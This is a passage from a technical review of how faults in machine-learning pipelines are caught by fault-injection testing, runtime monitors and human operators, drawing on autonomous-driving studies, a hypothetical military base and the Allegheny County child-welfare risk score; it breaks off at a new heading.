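More recent studies insert errors that a working perception system could make. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) used software to alter the information passed from perception to control. Their simulated car had to cross a street through a gap between five other cars that had the right of way. They compared 9,661 runs with the error software on to 8,695 runs with it off.

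| Inserted error | Odds of a collision, relative to runs without inserted errors |
|---|---|
| A crossing car is missing | 5.20 |
| The car cannot see part of the scene | 4.92 |
| Positions are rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 |
| A car appears that does not exist | 2.23 |
| Information arrives 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.81 |
| Distances are too long or too short by the same proportion | 1.46 (could be chance) |

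Without inserted errors, collisions occurred in about 1% of runs, so most crossings were still safe at five times the odds. These ratios understate the effect of an error when it occurs, because in about half of the runs the software decided once, at the start, whether to insert the error, with a probability between 1% and 50%. On average, about four in five of those runs would have contained no inserted error. The ranking of the errors is more informative than the size of the ratios, but it comes from one junction and a simple controller. Late information might matter more on a motorway than it did here.

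*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) shows that a short gap in perception can cause a collision after the gap has ended. In simulated motorway driving, the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. The car behind collided with it in 27.3% of runs, always after the vehicle had reappeared. The controller treated the vehicle as a newly detected object, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. Uber's software had a similar weakness in Tempe, where it discarded the woman's tracking history whenever it reclassified her.

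Neither of these studies changed an object's label. The critical faults that Jha and colleagues selected included relabelled obstacles, but each fault lasted only one frame. To find a fault like the one in Tempe before a crash, testers would have to make a label alternate for several seconds while the object moved normally. They could then vary how often the label changed and see when the predictions began to fail.

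### Scoring an error by its effect on the plan

Running thousands of simulations is slow, so developers usually judge a detector by its accuracy on recorded data. The standard measure, average precision, counts missing a distant car the same as missing one braking just ahead. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) proposes scoring a detector by how much its mistakes change the planned path.

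They trained a neural network on recorded drives to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds. For each future moment, the network gives a probability to every 30-centimetre square around the car. The tester runs it twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the detector's. The score, called *planning KL-divergence* (PKL), measures the difference between the two predictions:

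PKL = sum of P × ln(P / Q) over all squares and future moments

P is a square's probability given the true objects, and Q is its probability given the detected ones. A perfect detector scores zero, and higher scores are worse.

Suppose a planner has only two options, driving on and stopping, and assigns them probabilities of 90% and 10% when given the true objects. A false obstacle directly ahead changes these to 20% and 80%, which gives a PKL of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. A false parked car at the roadside changes them only to 88% and 12%, which gives a PKL of about 0.002. Average precision would count each error as one false detection.

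To check PKL against human judgement, Philion and colleagues chose scenes in which it disagreed with the *nuScenes detection score*, a widely used measure that combines average precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed. They asked online workers which of two sets of mistakes was more dangerous. The workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. This is modest evidence because it rests on opinions about danger rather than crash data, and some workers' comments suggested they had misunderstood the task.

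*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) found that PKL agreed with average precision overall, but not at junctions, in dense traffic, at high speed, at night or in rain. For one detector, average precision was similar when the car was standing still (0.49) and when it was moving very slowly (0.51), but PKL rose from 0.13 to 1.35. Most detection errors do not change a car's plan while it waits at a red light.

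PKL can also miss serious errors if the planned path happens to stay the same. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) describes a scene in which false objects close to the car greatly changed the costs that the planner assigned to its options but hardly changed its behaviour. A slightly different scene might have led the planner to a different choice. The paper proposes measuring the change in those costs instead, which requires a planner that calculates them.

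### Does accuracy predict driving?

Studies differ on whether these scores predict safe driving. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 detectors into the same simulated driving system. Ignoring the sign, average precision had a correlation of 0.81 with the overall driving score and 0.90 with the number of collisions. The nuScenes score correlated slightly more strongly. Two planner-based scores, which measure how far the planned path moves when the planner gets detected objects instead of true ones, had weaker correlations with collisions, from 0.65 to 0.77. The researchers did not test PKL itself.

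These results seriously challenge the claim that accuracy says little about safety, but the test favoured accuracy. The researchers calculated the detection scores from the same simulated drives in which they counted collisions, so the scores reflected the situations each detector had met. A developer with a fixed set of recordings lacks that advantage. Half of the detectors had also received only half of their training, which probably widened the differences in quality. A score that separates poor detectors from good ones may not help much in choosing between two good ones. Giving nearby objects more weight raised the correlation between average precision and collisions to 0.96, which supports the idea that some detection errors matter more than others.

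Recorded data were much less useful for models that turn sensor data directly into a driving plan. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 such models in simulation. Two previously recommended error scores had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. A new score that gives more weight to errors made when the model is uncertain had a correlation of 0.69. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, had already found that two models with identical prediction error can drive very differently.

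Aich and colleagues give several reasons why tests on recorded driving can miss important errors. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so an average score reveals little about performance in emergencies. A plan that is a metre too far left scores the same as one a metre too far right, even if there is a lorry on the left. On the road, a small error changes the car's position and therefore its next sensor readings, so errors can build up in a way that a recording cannot show.

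Average precision is therefore a sensible first way to screen detectors, but to find out whether a particular error is dangerous, a team has to run the pipeline with that error in it. The team also has to run the full pipeline after upgrading a component, because a more accurate component can make the whole system worse.

### A human in the loop as grounds for less testing

Safety reviewers also have to decide which functions need the most scrutiny. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) describes how the US Navy's weapon-safety reviewers did this under the military standard MIL-STD-882E, though the paper gives Nagy and Miller's own views, not Navy policy. The reviewers examine each function of a weapon and estimate the likelihood and harm of each possible outcome. Nagy and Miller count at least 15 functions and 31 root causes of AI failure,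 from mislabelled training data to operators who rely too much on the system, which gives at least 465 combinations to assess. That count treats each function separately, but 15 functions also form 105 pairs, and an error in one function might affect the other in its pair.

For interactions between people and machines, the paper recommends *interdependence analysis*. The analyst lists every task in a table and rates how reliably the machine and the person can each perform it. The analyst also records whether the person can observe what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it. Gaps in the table show which tasks have no backup. But the ratings are the analyst's judgement, so the analyst may record that an operator can check a classifier when nobody has tested whether they can.

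This matters because the standard requires a detailed code check for any function that reviewers rate as critical, and that check is impractical for a learned model. Nagy and Miller propose involving a person in the function, which lowers its criticality rating and removes the need for the code check. The classifier at the base could then avoid the strictest review because an operator approves every shot, even if that operator never sees the photograph. The lower rating is justified only if operators catch the classifier's mistakes.

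### Testing the operator

Testers can measure which component errors matter by inserting faults into recorded cases and replaying them to operators in a simulator. Suppose the base uses recordings of 400 vehicles. The testers leave 360 cases unchanged, all with correct outcomes, and insert one fault into each of the other 40, with ten faults each in the vehicle register, the classifier, the situation assessment and the planner.

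After inserting a fault, testers need to run every later component so that the screen shows what the fault would really produce. If they typed "rocket launcher" directly onto the screen, the threat level would stay low and operators would notice a contradiction that a real upstream fault would not create. Some inserted errors will disappear before they reach the recommendation. Testers should replace those cases or count them separately, because an operator who approves a correct recommendation has not missed an error.

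Test faults should be rare and unannounced, because operators who expect one every few minutes will search harder than they would on an ordinary shift. Some normal cases should look strange, so that operators can't do well by rejecting anything unusual. Some faults should hide a threat, for example by labelling a launcher as a farm lorry, to test whether operators raise an alarm when the system recommends nothing.

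| Measure | What testers record | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of wrong outputs that operators flag | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| False-alarm rate | Share of correct outputs that operators flag | 18 of 360 (5%) |
| Time to detection | Time from the output appearing to the flag | 20 of the 24 within the three-minute limit |
| Changed action | Share of wrong outputs that operators stop or correct in time | 16 of 40 (40%) |

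In this example, operators flagged 60% of the faults but prevented only 40% of the failures. Four flags came too late, and in four other cases an operator expressed doubt but then approved the recommendation. A test that recorded only flags would have overstated how well the operators prevented failures. The testers should also show the 40 cases without faults to a second group of operators. If that group also rejects several of them, some of the apparent catches probably came from general caution.

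Results for each stage are more useful than the average. The 24 catches might be all ten planner faults, eight assessment faults, four register faults and only two classifier faults. These operators would protect well against a faulty planner but poorly against a faulty classifier. However, two catches out of ten are compatible with a true catch rate between about 3% and 56%, so the base would need many more cases, spread over many operators, before relying on the difference between stages.

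The testers also have to allow for how rare faults are in service. In the test, one case in ten had a fault. If the rate in service is one in 100, then 10,000 cases would include 100 faults, and operators would flag 60 of them. They would also flag 5% of the 9,900 correct outputs, or 495. Only about one flag in nine would mark a real fault, and every false alarm could delay a correct response.

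## Can software detect the fault while the system is running?

A monitor cannot check an output against the right answer, because a pipeline that already had the right answer would not need the component. It has to look for inconsistencies instead. Designers can make it compare:

- two sensors. If a car's radar detects an obstacle where its camera shows an empty road, at least one of them is wrong.
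- successive moments. A cyclist should not turn into a lorry within half a second. A check of this kind would have flagged the changing labels in Tempe.
- an output and physical limits. A car cannot have moved 20 metres sideways since the last measurement.
- an input and the training data. A picture much darker than any in the training set may be beyond what the classifier has learned.

These checks miss errors that are consistent with all the data the monitor compares. The military base's radar tracks the farmer's lorry but cannot distinguish a lorry from a launcher, so its data are consistent with the wrong label. The threat level is also consistent because it is based on that label.

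### Finding the faulty component

A disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is wrong. To find the faulty one, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2023), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, combine many tests in a *diagnostic graph*, which links each test to the errors that could make it fail. For example, a test that compares obstacles from the camera and the lidar is linked to "camera misses an obstacle" and "lidar misses an obstacle". Other links record what the designers already know, such as that a wrong output means a fault in the component that produced it.

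Suppose the camera reports an empty road while the lidar and radar both report a deer. The camera–lidar and camera–radar tests fail, and the lidar–radar test passes. A camera error would explain this pattern, but so would the lidar and radar both reporting the same nonexistent deer.

The deterministic version picks the smallest set of faults that fits the test results, which here is the camera alone. The probabilistic version picks the most likely set, using error rates learned from past data. If the camera is wrong in 10% of cases, the lidar and radar are each wrong in 2%, and the errors are independent, the chance that only the camera is wrong is 0.10 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 9.6%. The chance that only the other two are wrong is 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.036%, so an error in the camera alone is over 250 times as likely. A third version trains a neural network to predict the faults directly from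 the test results.

Without the radar, one test would fail, and a single fault in either sensor would explain it. The smallest-set rule could not choose between the two sensors, but the probabilistic rule would favour a camera error by about five to one. The probabilistic rule also learns each test's false-alarm rate, so it may output no fault even when a test has failed.

Some sets of faults produce the same pattern of test results, so the tests alone cannot tell them apart. Antonante and colleagues call a graph *κ-diagnosable* if the pattern always identifies the faults correctly when there are at most κ. For the driving system they studied, κ was 5 if every test failed whenever something it checked was wrong. It was 3 if a test could pass when everything it checked was wrong, as can happen when two classifiers trained on similar data give the same wrong label. If a test could pass despite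 any error, κ was 0, so the method could not guarantee that it would identify even one fault. In the experiments, the deterministic version assumed tests of this last kind, which are the easiest to build.

#### Results in simulated traffic

The researchers tested the methods on Baidu's Apollo in a driving simulator. They compared the outputs of four components: the camera, lidar and radar detectors, and the component that combines their results. These four outputs form six pairs. For each pair, separate tests compared the number of obstacles, their positions and their classes, making 18 tests every 0.3 seconds. The scenarios included two turkeys, an overturned lorry, and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck.

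| Method | Accuracy in identifying the faults | Accuracy in detecting whether there was any fault |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely set of faults | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Neural network (GraphSAGE) | 92.8% | 76.7% |
| Blame the less reliable component in each failed test | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Blame every component in each failed test | 84.9% | 89.1% |

The probabilistic version was best at identifying faults, but a simple ranking of the components by reliability came within a percentage point of it. Reacting to any failed test worked better for raising a general alarm. The high accuracy figures somewhat overstate performance, because most possible errors are absent at any given moment and a method gets credit for each one it correctly reports as absent. The probabilistic version found only 67% of the errors that were present, and 85% of those it reported were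 real. Some test samples also came from within 0.3 seconds of a training sample, so accuracy on unfamiliar roads could be lower.

In a scenario absent from the training data, a deer crossed the road. The camera missed it, but the radar detected it, and the probabilistic monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then moved out of the radar's field of view and into the lidar's, but the lidar missed it too. For a few metres no test failed, so the alarm stopped while the deer was still ahead. Antonante and colleagues suggest fixing this with a test that does not assume an obstacle has vanished when it leaves one sensor's view.

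In ten runs of this scenario in varied light and weather, the alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms. This is good evidence that the monitor can give enough warning, but ten runs with the same deer are little evidence of how it would do on false alarms on ordinary roads.

### Unusual inputs and harmful errors

Detecting unusual inputs is a different task from detecting errors, because a classifier can mislabel a picture that closely resembles its training data and correctly label a strange one. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested monitors for both tasks on software that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft.

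One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the range the system was designed for. Another flagged pictures whose brightness, saturation or amount of detail was extreme compared with the training data. A third compared values from the model's last layer before the output with those that had accompanied correct detections in training. The runway detector made errors in 20.2% of 2,212 simulated pictures, judged by a strict standard for locating the runway.

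| Monitor | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Unusual pictures | 20% | 19% |
| Values inside the model | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The first two monitors flagged wrong outputs only slightly more often than correct ones. Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of all pictures and caught 48% of the errors. Rejecting the same number of pictures at random would have caught 41% of the errors, which is not much less.

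The monitor for unusual pictures was much more useful when the researchers damaged the pictures. With the strongest random noise, the detector made errors in 82% of pictures, and this monitor rejected every picture. The monitor that used the model's internal values caught only 6% of those errors, probably because the noise disrupted those values too. With the mildest noise, the detector still handled 68% of the pictures correctly, but the monitor for unusual pictures rejected nearly all of those as well.

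The researchers concluded that their monitors rejected too many good pictures for use in safety-critical systems. They deliberately used simple monitors, and better ones might reject fewer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring sensor data, context, data flow, and the model's response time and outputs, as well as checking for unusual inputs.

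### Weighing an error by its effect on the decision

Many perception errors are harmless, so a car that stopped for every detected error would make little progress. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) proposes raising an alarm only when an error endangers the car's planned path. Philion and colleagues' PKL score also measures an error's effect on the plan, but it requires the true positions of all objects, which a car on the road does not have.

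Suppose the radar detects a vehicle that the camera has missed. The monitor builds a second version of the scene that includes the vehicle and predicts how everyone might move in each version. It then gives each predicted future a risk score, based for example on distances and relative speeds, and estimates the *relative scenario risk*:

R = Pr(B > θ, given that A ≤ θ)

A is the risk score in the scene as the car perceives it, and B is the score in the alternative version. In the best-performing setting, the threshold θ was set so that 99% of the futures in the perceived scene scored below it. R is the probability that the situation is dangerous if the missing vehicle is there, given that it looks safe without it. R rises if the missed car is about to cross the planned path, but not if it is parked well away. The monitor raises an alarm if a cautious lower estimate of R exceeds 0.9.

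In 100 simulated scenarios with perception errors, 24 ended in a collision. The monitor raised an alarm in 22 of those and gave a false alarm in 5 of the other 76. A simpler method, which compared the probability of a collision in the two versions, caught the same number of collisions but gave a false alarm in about 57 of the 76. The new monitor's first alarm came an average of 4.7 seconds before the collision.

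The researchers assumed that another monitor had already identified the perception error, and they built the alternative scenes by adding slight noise to the simulator's true data. The results therefore show that software can sort dangerous errors from harmless ones once another monitor has identified them, but they don't show that software can find the errors.

### Rare faults and false alarms

When faults are rare, most of a monitor's warnings can be false, just as most of an operator's flags can be. If 50 of 10,000 cases contain a fault, a monitor that catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of fault-free cases raises 45 real warnings and about 498 false ones, so only about 8% of its warnings are real.

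Test results can hide this problem. If half of the cases contained a fault, as in Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone's training data, 95% of the same monitor's warnings would be correct.

One remedy is to require a second signal. The table shows averages and assumes that the second monitor has the same catch rate and false-alarm rate as the first.

| Rule for warning | Real warnings | False warnings | Share real | Faults missed |
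|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 45 | 498 | 8% | 5 |
| Both monitors, independent | 40.5 | 25 | 62% | 9.5 |
| Either monitor, independent | 49.5 | 970 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Both monitors, with shared false alarms | 40.5 | 249 | 14% | 9.5 |

Requiring both signals removes 95% of the false warnings but nearly doubles the number of missed faults. The reduction in false warnings also depends heavily on the two monitors producing them independently. In the last row, the second monitor repeats half of the first one's false warnings, perhaps because heavy rain affects both, and most of the benefit disappears. The monitors may also miss the same faults, in which case requiring both would add fewer than 4.5 missed faults.

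The second check has to run only when the first monitor gives a warning. A base that could not send a drone to look at all 10,000 vehicles might be able to send one to 543.

### What a warning should trigger

Acting on all 543 warnings is worthwhile if responding to a real one prevents more than about 11 times as much harm as responding to a false one causes. A second look at a vehicle before firing on it would easily meet this standard if there is time, but braking hard on a busy motorway might not.

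Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured this trade-off for simulated robot arms. They saved the simulation at regular intervals and replayed it from those points with different responses. In one of the two main settings, 14% of attempts failed by running out of time. A monitor designed to detect a lack of progress caught 88% of the failures and gave a false alarm in 7.25% of successful attempts. After a warning, the robot stopped and started again.

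The researchers measured costs in resets, counting both the reset itself and the time spent. Stopping a failing attempt early saved about 0.09 resets, whereas stopping a successful one cost about 1.24. The highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor is still worth having is:

break-even rate = p / (1 − p) × catch rate × (saving per real warning / cost per false warning)

With a failure rate p of 13.7%, this is 0.159 × 0.88 × (0.09 / 1.24), or about 1%. The actual false-alarm rate of 7.25% was far higher, so the robot would have done better without the monitor. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would help only if its false-alarm rate were below about 3%.

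Standard measures of detection and timing did not reveal this problem. They favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 cost comparisons showed that a monitor was better than having none. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) proposes another robot monitor, aiming for few false alarms and early detection. Both goals are sensible, but a monitor can improve on both and still cost more than it saves.

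These results depend on failures doing little harm, because the robots only ran out of time. If they had broken something, each correct warning would have prevented more harm, and more false alarms would have been acceptable. The response to a warning also matters. In 33 of 66 failed attempts, a scripted recovery (pausing, letting go of any object and pulling back) would at some point have given the robot a reasonable chance of success, compared with 14 for carrying on. Using this recovery instead of a restart cut the monitors' overhead by a factor of 3 to 13. With a deliberately degraded robot, though, the recovery reduced the number of rescuable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87. Engineers therefore need to test the response as well as the monitor.

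#### Falling back, asking for more data or warning the operator

An automatic fallback is safest when one action is acceptable whether or not the warning is right. A delivery robot on an empty pavement can usually stop, and the Cruise taxi could have stayed where it was. At the base, withholding fire is right if the vehicle is a farm lorry but may be fatal if it is a launcher. Withholding fire and sounding the shelter alarm would be safer than firing automatically or doing nothing.

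Requesting more data makes sense when the pipeline can safely wait, but more processing does not always improve the decision. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Pham Cong and Luong, 2026) compared driving decisions based on a quick analysis of a picture with decisions based on a more detailed analysis. Among the cases where the detailed analysis made the decision better or worse, it made it worse in 34% to 62%, depending on the dataset and driving system. In one case, it detected a bus that the quick analysis had missed but wrongly placed it in the car's path, so the car braked hard for no reason.

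Analysing every picture in detail did not reliably improve braking. If the system had known in advance which pictures would benefit, it could have removed 31% of the braking loss (a penalty for braking too little or unnecessarily) by analysing at most one picture in five in detail. In these tests, the detailed analysis used the same picture as the quick one, and its result replaced the quick result. A second camera angle would provide new evidence, and a pipeline could combine the two results instead of discarding one.

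A warning helps only if the operator has time to check it and can see evidence beyond the output in question. The alert in Tempe came too late for the operator to do either. When there is more time, the pipeline can delay any irreversible action until the operator responds, but people may still override the warning, as commanders reportedly did before the Minab strike.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying, for each condition a monitor checks, the threshold, the response, the deadline for responding and who has authority to resolve the problem. It also recommends deciding in advance what happens if the monitor itself fails. Otherwise, the operator cannot tell a failed monitor from one that has detected no problem.

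## How often do operators notice an upstream fault?

An operator who stops a failure usually takes three steps. At the military base, the operator has to see a sign of the fault, such as pipes in the photograph of the supposed rocket launcher, conclude that the label is wrong, and reject the recommendation. If 80% of operators see the sign, 60% of those conclude that the label is wrong, and 80% of those reject the recommendation, operators prevent only 38% of the failures. A study of a single step can therefore overstate how many failures operators prevent.

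People can also make the right decision without noticing the fault, by giving the recommendation little weight. This makes the closest field evidence, from a child-protection hotline, harder to interpret.

### A miscalculated risk score

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced software to help hotline workers decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. The software uses county records in two models. One predicts whether someone will report the child again, and the other predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home. The worker sees one score from 1 to 20, the highest that either model gives any child in the case. If the removal score is 18 or more, the software flags the case for mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated.

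The fault was upstream of the models, which worked as designed. When the software queried the county's databases during a call, some queries wrongly returned zero, so the calculation omitted parts of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers had seen with the scores the same models produced from corrected inputs.

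Wrong scores were common. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) report on 10,946 cases from after the launch. About 22% of the displayed scores matched the corrected ones, while 53% were too low and 24% too high. Most of the errors were small, and 10% of cases had an error of more than five points. But even a small error could remove a flag. Of the 2,849 cases that should have been flagged, 69% had no flag.

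The workers' decisions matched the corrected scores more closely than the displayed ones. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, since social workers opened a welfare case after more than half of the investigations in the too-low group, compared with 15% of the other investigations in that score range.

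The evidence about wrong flags is weaker. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases but only 57% of those that should not have had a flag. The follow-up counted just 41 wrongly flagged cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. After adjusting for the corrected score, the type of allegation and other factors, Fogliato and colleagues found signs of the opposite effect: a wrong flag was associated with about 2.4 times the odds of an investigation, although this result narrowly missed their strict threshold for statistical significance. Investigations of wrongly flagged cases also seemed less likely to lead to services for the family. The workers may therefore have resisted wrong scores fairly well but wrong flags less well.

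Besides the score, the workers had heard the call and could look up the family in the county's data system, which held the correct values. They also entered the details of the case before the score appeared. A call and its report took 25 to 35 minutes on average (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*). The software did not display the inputs to its score, so a worker could not see there that it had counted a family's past reports as zero.

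### Better decisions without finding the fault

Cheng and Chouldechova report that the workers did not know about the fault, which lasted until February 2019, two and a half years after the launch. The workers made thousands of sensible decisions on individual cases without discovering that the software was misreading the databases. If the same pattern held at a base, operators might stop many wrong shots while the classifier continued to mislabel lorries.

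It is also unclear how often the workers suspected that a particular score was wrong. A worker who never looked at the score would still investigate more of the cases with too-low scores, because those families were at higher risk. The errors were also not random, since Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict their size from other features of the case. Their comparison is good evidence that workers did not blindly follow the scores, but it cannot distinguish workers who spotted an error from those who relied on the call and the records from the start.

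The corrected score is also an imperfect standard, because it is still a prediction and some of its inputs changed after the call for ordinary reasons, such as investigators identifying a different person as the alleged perpetrator.

The workers still made some use of the software. After the launch, they investigated 77% of the cases with a corrected removal score of 18 or more, up from 65%, and a smaller share of the other cases than before. The increase is surprising because most of those high-risk cases were missing their flag. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the displayed scores were still fairly high, and that the software may have led workers to pay more attention to family history.

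The score seems to have had a modest influence on individual decisions. In Cheng and Chouldechova's analysis, which held other recorded features of the case constant, each extra point on the displayed score was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the chance of an investigation. Cases whose displayed score was too low were 12 percentage points more likely to be investigated than cases correctly given the same score, while those whose score was too high were only about 4 percentage points less likely.

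Workers therefore compensated much more for scores that were too low. One likely reason is that a long history of reports is easy to see in the records, whereas a worker who doubts a high score has to conclude that nothing in them justifies it. Cheng and Chouldechova also suggest that workers may prefer an unnecessary investigation to leaving a child in danger. The direction of the error also mattered to judges in Maryland. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) of sentencing recommendations that contained human calculation errors. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences but to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. A single catch rate can hide these differences between errors in opposite directions.

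More recent evidence suggests another way to make good decisions without detecting errors. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If Allegheny's workers did the same, wrong mid-range scores would have done little harm even when nobody questioned them, but wrong flags, which depend on extreme scores, would have done more.

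### Following advice that the instruments contradict

Laboratory results are less favourable. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor gauges while doing other tasks in a simple flight simulation. Some had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. These students responded to only 59% of the events the aid failed to announce, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although it contradicted gauges they knew to be reliable.

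The comparison between the two groups is strong evidence that the aid caused the missed events. Students with the aid could wait for an announcement instead of having to watch the gauges like unaided students. The 65% figure has no comparison group because students without the aid received no instructions to follow.

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) used a task closer to the one at the military base. Eighteen participants decided which military units should attack which targets. One aid only supplied information, while three others recommended attacks in different forms. The aids were right in either 60% or 80% of cases. At 80%, wrong recommendations reduced participants' accuracy more than wrong information did. At 60%, both reduced it.

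Neither experiment shows at which step people went wrong. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) comes closer. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system while an automated aid diagnosed the system's faults. They could check a diagnosis by opening displays of the system's raw data, so the researchers could see which data each person opened before accepting a wrong diagnosis.

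Some people who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the displays they needed. Others had opened them but apparently missed the contradiction, which the researchers compared to looking without seeing. A third group discounted the contradictory data and trusted the aid. A record that an operator opened the photograph at the base would therefore not prove that the operator noticed the pipes, let alone doubted the label.

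People are better at judging AI advice when they are good at the underlying task. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked volunteers to judge from video whether blood was flowing or had stalled in vessels in a mouse's brain. The volunteers first worked alone and then with advice from simulated AI assistants. Highly proficient volunteers could generally tell when to follow the advice, and most maintained or improved their accuracy. Novices improved but did not reach the AI's accuracy. Results varied most among volunteers who were about as accurate as the AI; the advice helped some and harmed others.

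The kind of error also mattered. The volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones. When the researchers set the AI to miss fewer stalls and raise more false alarms, the volunteers could reject many of the false alarms, which were flowing vessels. The same overall accuracy can therefore be more or less useful depending on whether users can recognise the AI's mistakes.

### Do failures cost more when automation selects the decision?

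Rovira and colleagues' result raises the question of whether people cope better with automation that only informs them. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments and ranked each form of automation by how much of the work it did across Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's four functions.

More automation improved performance while the automation worked but worsened it when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information and also selected an action. People who have to choose an action themselves probably stay more aware of the situation, and the analysis found that this awareness fell as automation increased. Because the researchers combined the experiments by statistical significance, their results are better evidence for the direction of the effect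 than for its size.

The boundary separates kinds of automation, not the points where a fault can enter. At the base, the classifier's fault affects the information, but the operator sees it as a recommendation to fire. Without the planner, the operator would have to choose the response and might think more about the vehicle, but that would not help much if the screen still showed only "hostile launcher". The finding therefore supports giving operators a larger part in the decision, but they also need evidence unaffected by the fault.

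Manzey and colleagues compared aids that automated different amounts of the work, and people followed wrong diagnoses from every type. A wrong diagnosis can mislead someone whether or not the software also proposes a repair.

### Experts reviewing AI scores

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 people in the United States, conducted in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did so at least some of the time. The survey relied on self-reports and did not test whether people found the mistakes.

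*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured how often people noticed errors made by an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing, without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw its scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had told them that the AI could be wrong, but not that some of the scores were deliberate errors.

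The analysis used 26 planted errors, each at least two points away from the AI's original score. The experts caught 44% of them, counting an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as a catch. They also disagreed this strongly with 10% of the AI's correct scores. The catch rate rose with the size of the error, from 29% for two points to 41% for three and 55% for four. Experts caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh.

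#### The sensitivity index

A catch rate is hard to interpret alone because a reviewer can raise it by flagging more of everything. The *sensitivity index*, d′, combines it with the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For these experts, z(0.44) is −0.15 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.13.

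Suppose the expert finds every AI score suspicious to some degree and flags those above a certain level. Suspicion varies from score to score, but planted errors arouse more of it on average. A d′ of 1.13 means that average suspicion is 1.13 standard deviations higher for planted errors than for correct scores. With a d′ of zero, the expert could not tell errors from correct scores. With 1.13, the expert can do so to some extent, but many errors still seem less suspicious than many correct scores.

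If experts changed only how readily they flagged a score, the same sensitivity would produce these combinations:

| False-alarm rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 61% |
| 56% | 90% |

Experts told to be more suspicious could therefore catch 90% of the errors only if they also flagged more than half of the correct scores. To catch more errors without more false alarms, they would need better evidence, more skill or more time. The invented test at the military base, with a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, corresponds to a much higher d′ of 1.90.

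The calculation assumes that both kinds of score produce bell curves of equal width, which seems reasonable here. It implies that a randomly chosen planted error would arouse more suspicion than a randomly chosen correct score about 79% of the time. Dong and colleagues measured 77% using the full range of agreement ratings.

#### Why the experts rarely changed their ratings

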